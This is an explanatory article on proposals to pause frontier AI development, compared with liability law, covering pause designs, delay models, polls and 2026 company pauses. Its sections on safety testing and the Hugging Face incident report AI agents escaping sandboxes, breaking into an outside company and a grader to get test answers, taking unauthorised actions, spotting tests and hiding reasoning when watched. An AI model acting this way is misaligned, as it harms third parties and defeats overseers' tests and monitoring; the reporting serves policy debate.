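# Pausing frontier AI development: whether it can work, and how it relates to liability law

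## What is meant by a pause, and what by liability?

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have argued over whether AI developers should temporarily stop training their most powerful models. These *frontier models* are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. Most of them are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A *pause* (or moratorium) is a halt to training or releasing models above a stated limit, either for a set time or until some condition is met. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, a much older concept that is not specific to AI.

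The campaigners who made the idea of a pause famous asked for liability at the same time, although the two can look like alternatives. A government could halt frontier AI development, or it could let companies continue and make them pay when something goes wrong. Each term covers several quite different arrangements.

### Where development can slow down

A model passes through several stages before anyone outside the company can use it, and a rule can apply at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of these stages. Developers first gather and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In *pretraining*, they run a model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a general "base model". In *post-training*,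 they refine it, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, which takes less computing power and more human labour. They then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, filters and web access. Finally, they deploy it inside the company or to the outside world.

Models used to improve mainly because developers made pretraining bigger. Since January 2025, according to the same experts, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. So a rule that stopped only new pretraining runs would let developers keep improving their existing base models, possibly by a lot.

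A developer does not have to release a model once it is finished. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustment before it released GPT-4, a delay that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites as an example of companies keeping developments to themselves. *Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give good reasons to treat it as a separate stage. Companies often run in-house versions that lack the refusals of the public ones, and may let them write code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Kwon and Casper also note that internal use affects later releases, since a company that uses its best model for AI research is deciding what the public will get next and how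 soon. At the extreme, this becomes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their more capable successors, and a freeze on public releases would not prevent it.

The definition of internal deployment is disputed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "unreleased" only for models that nobody but the developer can use, and links internal deployment to "privileged tasks" such as AI research, safety evaluation and the upkeep of core infrastructure. A rule about unreleased models would therefore not cover a model that the public can use and that also does research inside the laboratory.

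Some people want to slow down at the last stage only. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, suggested in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). A columnist in Observer (2026) makes the comparison with medicine: drug companies go on inventing compounds, some of them dangerous, while regulators decide what reaches the pharmacy. This protects customers. It does much less about a model that causes trouble before it is a product. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names as one of his two main worries an incident of that kind, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets and tried to break into the system that was grading them. (Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that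 makes Claude.)

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal is to pause training. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made it in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and in a way that others could check. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists measures for lawmakers to put in place, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and "liability for AI-caused harm".

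Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, advised on the text and signed it. The total later passed 31,000. The early list contained some false names because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, and critics objected to it. The institute responded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) by using *training compute* as a proxy for power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The institute also conceded in the FAQs that the governance work on its list would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate.

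They took no such break. Looking back in 2026, Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could have done much with the extra months. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying their failings would have taught researchers little about later systems. He now believes extra time would be useful, because current models are capable enough to be worth studying.

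ChatGPT would have stayed online even if every laboratory had complied. The institute said explicitly that it did not want to halt systems already on the market, though it acknowledged that AI of any capacity causes harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Later, much stricter proposals have the same gap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that under a treaty limiting new training, models at least as powerful as today's would probably remain in unrestricted use, and that they would continue to produce incidents. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A limit on new training would not help someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam that uses an existing model.

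The regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) considers would let people keep running existing AI systems because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created a catastrophically dangerous system, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as its training.

### Kinds of pause

Proposals for a pause differ in what they would halt, the limit above which the halt would apply, how long it would last, and what would end it. People who agree on one of these often disagree on the rest.

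A pause could apply to many activities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) surveys plans to halt training and release, stop the production of new AI chips worldwide, and ban particular lines of research into better algorithms.

The limit is usually a quantity of training compute, because outsiders can estimate it and because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion operations) and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is below what some existing models used. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and Finke points out that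 capping it would not pause progress, since better data and algorithms would keep making models more capable. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a cap to rationing a car's fuel while engineers improve the engine. The proposed agreement therefore also restricts research. The alternative is to set the limit by capability, for instance at the point where a model can copy itself or carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. A capability limit is closer to what people fear, but Finke notes that nobody has yet defined such levels in a way that would hold up against a developer trying to get round them.

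A pause can end after a fixed term or when a condition is met. A fixed term is easy to verify, but it can expire before the danger has passed, and developers who expect it to lapse can prepare to train intensively as soon as it does. A condition such as expert agreement that the risk has fallen addresses the danger directly but is much harder to verify. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty; they mostly cover states that want to leave early. He recommends combining the two approaches, with five years of limits during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing them. His proposal also includes a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

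The main positions in the debate sort roughly as follows.

| Kind | What stops | Limit | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | At least six months | The date, or finished safety rules (unclear) |
| Conditional pause | Work to make a model more powerful | A dangerous capability | As long as the problem takes to fix | Proof that the company can control the model |
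| Indefinite moratorium | Training, and often research | Usually training compute | Open, perhaps decades | Ability to go further safely |
| Ban | Development of superintelligence | AI that surpasses humans in most fields | Permanent | Nothing planned |
| Pacing | Nothing; capability grows more slowly | Each step up in capability | Continuing | Each step waits for its safeguards |

The entry for the letter is unclear because the Future of Life Institute described the pause in two ways. The signatories asked for a pause of "at least" six months, without saying what should happen if the safety rules were not ready by then. Three weeks later, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described the demand as a pause *until* laboratories had such rules in place, which is a conditional pause and could last for years.

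Rodriguez compares a conditional pause to a building site, where engineers may add floors as long as they can show that the structure is sound, and stop to repair any crack they find. A company with a convincing safety case would lose almost no time. An indefinite moratorium, by contrast, pauses the whole industry. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want one because they think developers are not on track to solve *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

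A *ban* is a prohibition with no planned end, usually on *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses humans in most fields. Some authors hold that humanity should never build certain kinds of AI. The best-known text calling for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. These two conditions make the proposal closer to an indefinite moratorium than to a strict ban, though most people call it a ban.

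*Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, for instance through waiting periods between models or a compute ceiling that rises slightly each year. The term is Amodei's, and he distinguishes it from a pause. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Others use the term for weaker measures. The Observer columnist, for example, takes it to mean stricter checks before release while research continues at full speed.

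All of these except a purely voluntary slowdown need some form of *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. And in American politics "AI moratorium" often refers to a different thing altogether, a freeze on state AI laws, such as the three-year one in a draft bill that Broadband Breakfast described in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). (The legal term for federal law overriding state law is *preemption*.)

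### Liability

Liability usually begins with an injury. The injured person sues, and if the claim succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay *damages*, normally enough to cover the loss. Sometimes the court adds *punitive damages* to punish the defendant or deter others.

Whether a developer is liable depends largely on what the injured person has to prove. Under *negligence*, the defendant pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays whether or not it took care. Suppose a developer tests a model as thoroughly as anyone could ask, and the model still brings down a hospital's computers. The hospital would probably get nothing from the developer under negligence, but it would be paid under strict liability.

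Both standards have supporters in the debate over AI. In its 2023 policy brief, the Future of Life Institute recommended strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, although the brief explains liability as a cost for failing to exercise diligence, which is an argument for negligence. Amodei prefers something close to negligence. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei writes that companies should answer for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that safety needs regulation as well as liability.

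A company pays damages after the harm, but the prospect of paying can change what it does beforehand. Suppose a developer believes that a release has a 2 percent chance of doing $500 million of damage. If it expects to pay for all of that, the release costs it $10 million on average. Another month of testing that halves the chance is then worth $5 million, and the company will wait if waiting costs less. If the company has only $100 million, it can lose no more than that, so the expected cost of release drops to $2 million and the month of testing is worth only $1 million. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court might award, so the threat of them deters it too little. Lawmakers can also weaken the threat on purpose with a *safe harbour*, which protects those who meet a stated standard from liability.

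A pause applies before any harm has happened. It covers every developer above the threshold, careful or reckless, and no company can pay to be exempt. Liability acts mostly after harm and by putting a price on it. It lets the developer, who usually knows most about the model, decide when to release it, and it can also cover products that a training pause leaves in use.

Courts can also issue an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it, which looks more like a pause. A judge can sometimes grant one before the damage is done. It normally binds only the parties to the case, so an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to continue.

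## Would a pause make AI safer, and what would it cost?

Supporters of a pause want to give researchers time to learn to control existing models and governments time to write rules. Meanwhile, people would go without any benefits that more powerful models would have brought, and rivals might use the time to catch up.

### Who wants what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), take the hardest line. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom thinks they would accept superintelligence after some very long delay.

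The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, treats a pause as a first step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the best course is "to pause AI R&D as soon as possible". Lifland argues that this would give the United States more time and show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

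Amodei rejects any stop or pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely. He does want the industry to slow down during the coming period, which he considers the most dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough. He argues that someone racing towards a cliff should not just ease off the gas but "hit the brakes" (Common Dreams, 2026).

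Others oppose both a pause and a slowdown. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, of three Washington think tanks, responded to the 2023 open letter within about a week. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, they argued that limiting AI development, even temporarily, "would raise more strategic challenges than it solves". President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

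In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research. The number of signatories later passed 1,200. The leading companies believe they are close to automating that research, and the signatories see a real risk that capabilities will then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories include Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then told CNN that they welcomed the idea of being able to slow down, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees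 at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Headlines like that one overstate the request. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later and took no position on whether to slow down now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter, thinks so many people could sign it because they didn't have to agree that it was time to slow down, or on how bad the danger was (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Signatories' comments on the website support his explanation. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response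 to a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the laboratories are worried about automated research, but weak evidence that they want a pause.

### Does safety research need time, or newer models?

Some methods for checking whether a model is safe have started to fail. Rodriguez describes researchers' tests of Astra, a recent OpenAI model that is extremely good at hacking. Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in those tests proved little. Researchers also read a model's *chain of thought*, the written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

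If capabilities keep rising while the tests get worse, testing will fall further behind. A pause would stop capabilities from rising. Researchers could then spend a year or more working out how to test and control existing models, without new ones arriving every few months and making part of that work obsolete.

The usual objection to a pause is that safety researchers cannot study a system that nobody has built. Amodei raised it against the 2023 letter, and he compares alignment work on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom generalises the objection. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, because researchers could then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to work on its own safety problems. He guesses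 that safety research would progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, at the ordinary rate for several more years, and very little after that. If he is right, safety work is most useful just after the dangerous capability appears, and researchers would use a pause that came too early to study the wrong systems.

The objection was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If he is right, researchers have plenty to study without training more powerful models, and his case against a pause has to rest on his other reasons. He and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much studying remains. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many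 years, even if AI systems speed up the safety research, and he calls the companies' plans for that "nebulous".

Nobody has shown with evidence whether a pause would make AI safer, and it is hard to see how they could. Researchers have no agreed list of remaining alignment problems to measure progress against. Common Dreams reports that two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, a company that pauses until it can show its model is safe might pause for a very long time, or might get official approval that means little.

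### Would capabilities jump when the pause ends?

While training is paused, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers could use all of this at once, and a single new model might bring several years' worth of progress. The stock of unused chips and methods is known as an *overhang*. Bostrom fears that the resulting advance would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adjust to the models in between. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and by then nobody can govern them.

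Suppose, for illustration, that the chips available for a training run and the efficiency of the algorithms each double every year. After a three-year pause, a developer could train with eight times the chips and eight times the efficiency, a 64-fold step. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same point on the same date in three four-fold steps. The overhang therefore leaves capabilities no higher than they would have been anyway, but it removes the intermediate models and the chance to discover a problem while it is still small. The real jump would probably be smaller than 64-fold, because companies buy chips largely to train and sell better models, and a long pause gives them less reason to buy.

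The stock of unused methods and chips that builds up during a pause, called the overhang, depends on what the pause covers. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while the rest of the company's research continued. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the delay, but the result suggests that halting only large training runs would delay those capabilities briefly and leave a stock of new methods ready to use when the pause ended. A halt that also covered research and chip production would leave a much smaller overhang but be far harder to enforce. A compute ceiling that rises a little each year lets developers use the overhang gradually, which is one advantage of pacing over a complete stop.

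### What does a year of delay cost?

Opponents of a pause usually begin with medicine. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, who had recently served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, had seen Cleveland Clinic researchers use AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early and to look for treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They also expected AI to make energy cheaper by improving existing nuclear reactors and helping to control future fusion reactors. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

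Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

Rodriguez replies that existing models would stay in use during a pause, and she thinks people have explored very little of what they can do. This rebuts much of the 2023 argument, since a tool that already detects strokes would continue to do so. But it doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which concerns cures that only a much more capable system could find.

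Another reply is that AI is often not the bottleneck. Bostrom himself expects no quick fall in death rates from systems just short of AGI, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But this helps the case for a pause less than it seems to, because if a drug needs eight years of trials either way, discovering it a year later still means patients get it a year later.

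A pause would hurt some people more than others. A healthy 25-year-old can wait five years for safer AI and still expect most of the benefit, while a 75-year-old with heart disease may die before it arrives. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor would gain the most from faster development, and that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off should want shorter delays. He also lists recession and general pessimism among the possible effects of a pause, but doesn't estimate their size. The economic loss is the least developed part of the argument on both sides.

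### Would a temporary pause end, and who would control it?

Bostrom gives two reasons why officials might never end a moratorium. First, they may procrastinate. When the ban is due to end, the danger of going ahead is immediate and the benefits are some way off, so they extend it for a year and then face the same choice again. Second, people with that kind of influence are seldom very old or very ill, so they personally lose little by waiting. A global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development would not continue anywhere to show people what they were missing.

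Enforcing a pause would also give governments more power. To stop anyone from training a large model, a government needs to know who has the chips and what they are doing with them, and Bostrom worries that such a system of control could push the world toward totalitarianism. A pause with an exemption for national security might be worse in some ways. Development would move from civilian companies to the military, with less transparency, more emphasis on destructive uses and a greater risk that somebody uses AI to stage a coup.

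Careful drafting, such as the five-year limits in Finke's proposed treaty, can reduce some of the risk that a pause outlasts its purpose. Bostrom notes that a leading company that pauses on its own creates no enforcement agency, and that its pause ends when a competitor catches up. He also thinks that competition would usually prevent endless delay. But the features that make a pause easy to end also make it weak, so a global pause with strict verification is the most likely both to hold and to outlast its purpose.

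How much that matters depends on what one fears. For Yudkowsky and Soares, decades without superintelligence would be a success. A later government can also lift a ban that has gone on too long, but nobody can undo an extinction. Racing ahead concentrates power too, in the few companies that own the best models. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI.

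### Does a pause hand the lead to careless developers?

If the most careful companies stop and the others do not, the next frontier model will come from a less careful company, and the pause will have made things worse. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole make this argument about countries. They note that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme, and they think well-meaning actors will need advanced AI to block hostile ones.

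Axios describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI made allowance for this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, which lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She expects automated research to make the problem worse. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If its competitor has thousands of automated researchers working around the clock, the same pause could put it several months' worth of progress behind, and the gap would keep growing.

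This is a very good argument against pausing alone. It applies much less to a pause that everyone joins, which is what the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to an American halt that China does not match, so Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still oppose one. If so, Amodei's opposition rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay for that belief.

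The objection also assumes that today's leading companies are the careful ones. They do test their models more than they have to. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in their task, and Amodei admits that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

A company that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work, which is a middle option between pausing alone and pausing together with its competitors. If it is six months ahead, it can spend four of them on extra testing and still release first. Bostrom considers this the most attractive kind of pause, with few of the dangers of a government ban. But he says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and the lead is only a few months. Lifland wants many years rather than months, and therefore thinks international coordination is probably unavoidable.

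### How long a pause would be worth it?

A simple model shows how these disagreements fit together. Let the value of the future be 1 if AI arrives today and does no catastrophic harm, and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. Then the expected value of a future in which AI arrives after a pause of T years is

V(T) = (1 − p(T)) · e^(−cT), with p(T) = p0 · e^(−rT).

Here p0 is the risk of catastrophe if nobody pauses, r is the rate at which that risk falls during the pause, and c is the share of the future's value that the world loses with each year of delay.

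Waiting a little longer lowers the risk, p, at a rate of r·p and loses value at a rate of c·(1 − p), so delay is worthwhile as long as r·p is greater than c·(1 − p). Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by 30 percent a year (r), while delay loses 1 percent of the value a year (c). At the start, waiting gains 3 percentage points a year and loses 0.9, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss after about 3.8 years, when the risk is down to 3.2 percent.

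If the risk instead falls by only 5 percent a year, waiting gains 0.5 points but still loses 0.9, so it is best not to pause at all. With this starting risk and this loss from waiting, a delay is worthwhile only if r is above 9 percent a year.

| Starting risk (p0) | Yearly cost (c) | Best pause if r is 5% | Best pause if r is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | None | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 2.5% | None | 0.9 years |
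| 10% | 0.1% | 33 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 1% | 22 years | 9 years |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows that each of them matters. Someone who puts the starting risk at 50 percent should want a pause of decades even if safety research is slow. But most of the arguments about a pause are about r, which nobody has measured. If safety research needs newer models, r is low. If an overhang causes a jump in capabilities when the pause ends, some of the risk comes back. If careless developers carry on while careful ones stop, r could be negative, and every month of the pause would add to the risk.

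In the model's 30 percent case, a pause of the best length raises the expected value from 0.90 to 0.93. A ten-year pause, which is more than twice that length, has an expected value of 0.90, about the same as not pausing.

Bostrom's published model has the same structure, with deaths during the delay as the harm from waiting. He considers only the interests of people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. He assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, a person with 40 years to live gains on average from a launch unless the chance of annihilation is above 97 percent (since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40). This threshold depends heavily on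 the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a person's remaining life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. A starting risk of 10 percent and an r of 30 percent give about one year, against 3.8 in the simpler model, mainly because his yearly cost is 2.5 percent instead of 1. That cost looks too high for short delays. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 percent of the world's population, roughly a third of his rate. With 0.8 percent in his formula, the best delay comes to nearly five years.

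The more elaborate versions of Bostrom's model include the safety windfall, and in them the best policy is usually a pause of months or a few years that begins once AGI exists. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The AI Futures Project wants nearly the opposite, which is to stop before AI can automate its own research. The disagreement depends on whether anyone could still stop once AGI exists. Bostrom assumes that a decision-maker could delay deploying a finished AGI for the optimal length of time. Rodriguez reports that some experts think this is too late, because by then hackers could steal the AGI or it could try to escape.

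Bostrom also leaves out future generations. If they count, those who die during a pause are a tiny part of what is at stake, and the best pause can be very long, as he showed in a 2003 paper. In a LessWrong comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote of the focus on existing people that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". But even someone who cares about the long run has to count the other dangers that advanced AI might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction when the risk from AI is high relative to the combined risk from other sources, such as engineered pandemics, and tends to raise it when the risk from AI is relatively low.

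In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology while still learning how dangerous it is. In the published version, they conclude that adoption should be gradual and typically *convex*, which means slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a technology that improves quickly also puts more at risk while society is still learning about it. They tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*. Their work supports a slow rollout more than a halt to training. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is more sceptical of restrictions imposed in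 advance and finds that liability after the fact outperforms them in many scenarios.

### What does the public want?

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of US adults said AI is moving too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the NORC summary, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The share choosing "too fast" is lower in some polls, such as a survey of voters in Semafor's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), where it was half.

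In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS in September 2026, and very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most preferred to slow it down, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are closer to Amodei's position than to a moratorium, and they have the same difficulty as his, because it is not easy to slow down and stay ahead at once.

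In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose a careful approach that manages the risks when asked to pick between that and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. However, a "careful approach" is easy to agree with, and people can favor one without supporting a pause.

Opposition is firmer when the question is about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of the voters opposed companies building superintelligence. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure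 computers.

Researchers seem no more eager for a slowdown than other people. In a survey of 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning, conducted by the news site Cybernews, nearly 40 percent said development of the most advanced systems should slow down (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower.

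## What happened when developers and governments paused before?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training, which provides some real evidence about pauses. The evidence is limited because the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. Scientists and governments had halted risky research and products before then, and some of what happened in those cases applies to AI.

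### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the 2026 pauses stem from a security test that went wrong. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The models worked as *agents*, which take many steps without a person directing each one. Each agent was supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Agents that were stuck on very hard tasks found ways out. They communicated through an improvised message board, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using such a message board in late May, but the company did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

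OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

The table lists the pauses and delays that followed. *Reinforcement learning* is the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

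| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some other research | Two weeks | OpenAI's decision, after security work |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The same | That run | Smaller runs to test safeguards | Until 28 August | OpenAI's decision |
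| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and tool use of its most capable models | Public products | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs, after its own agents tested the defences |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions | A public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open | No end reported |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Outside hacking tests, riskier training environments, new product features | Other training, model releases | Several weeks | New monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
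| Anthropic, next model | None (a precaution) | Start of pretraining | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic's judgment that its safety work is ready |
| Anthropic, new releases | Filters against misuse not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Open | Better filters |
| Anthropic, waiting period | None (a precaution) | Use of a new frontier model to build more capable ones | Safety and security research | 14 days per model | The date |

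### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

OpenAI's first response, on 20 July, was to shut down the service that ran code for its models during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then let workloads resume one at a time, as each met stricter security rules. No regulator could have acted that quickly, because none yet knew what had happened.

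OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for the cost or the delays. It reported that the new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

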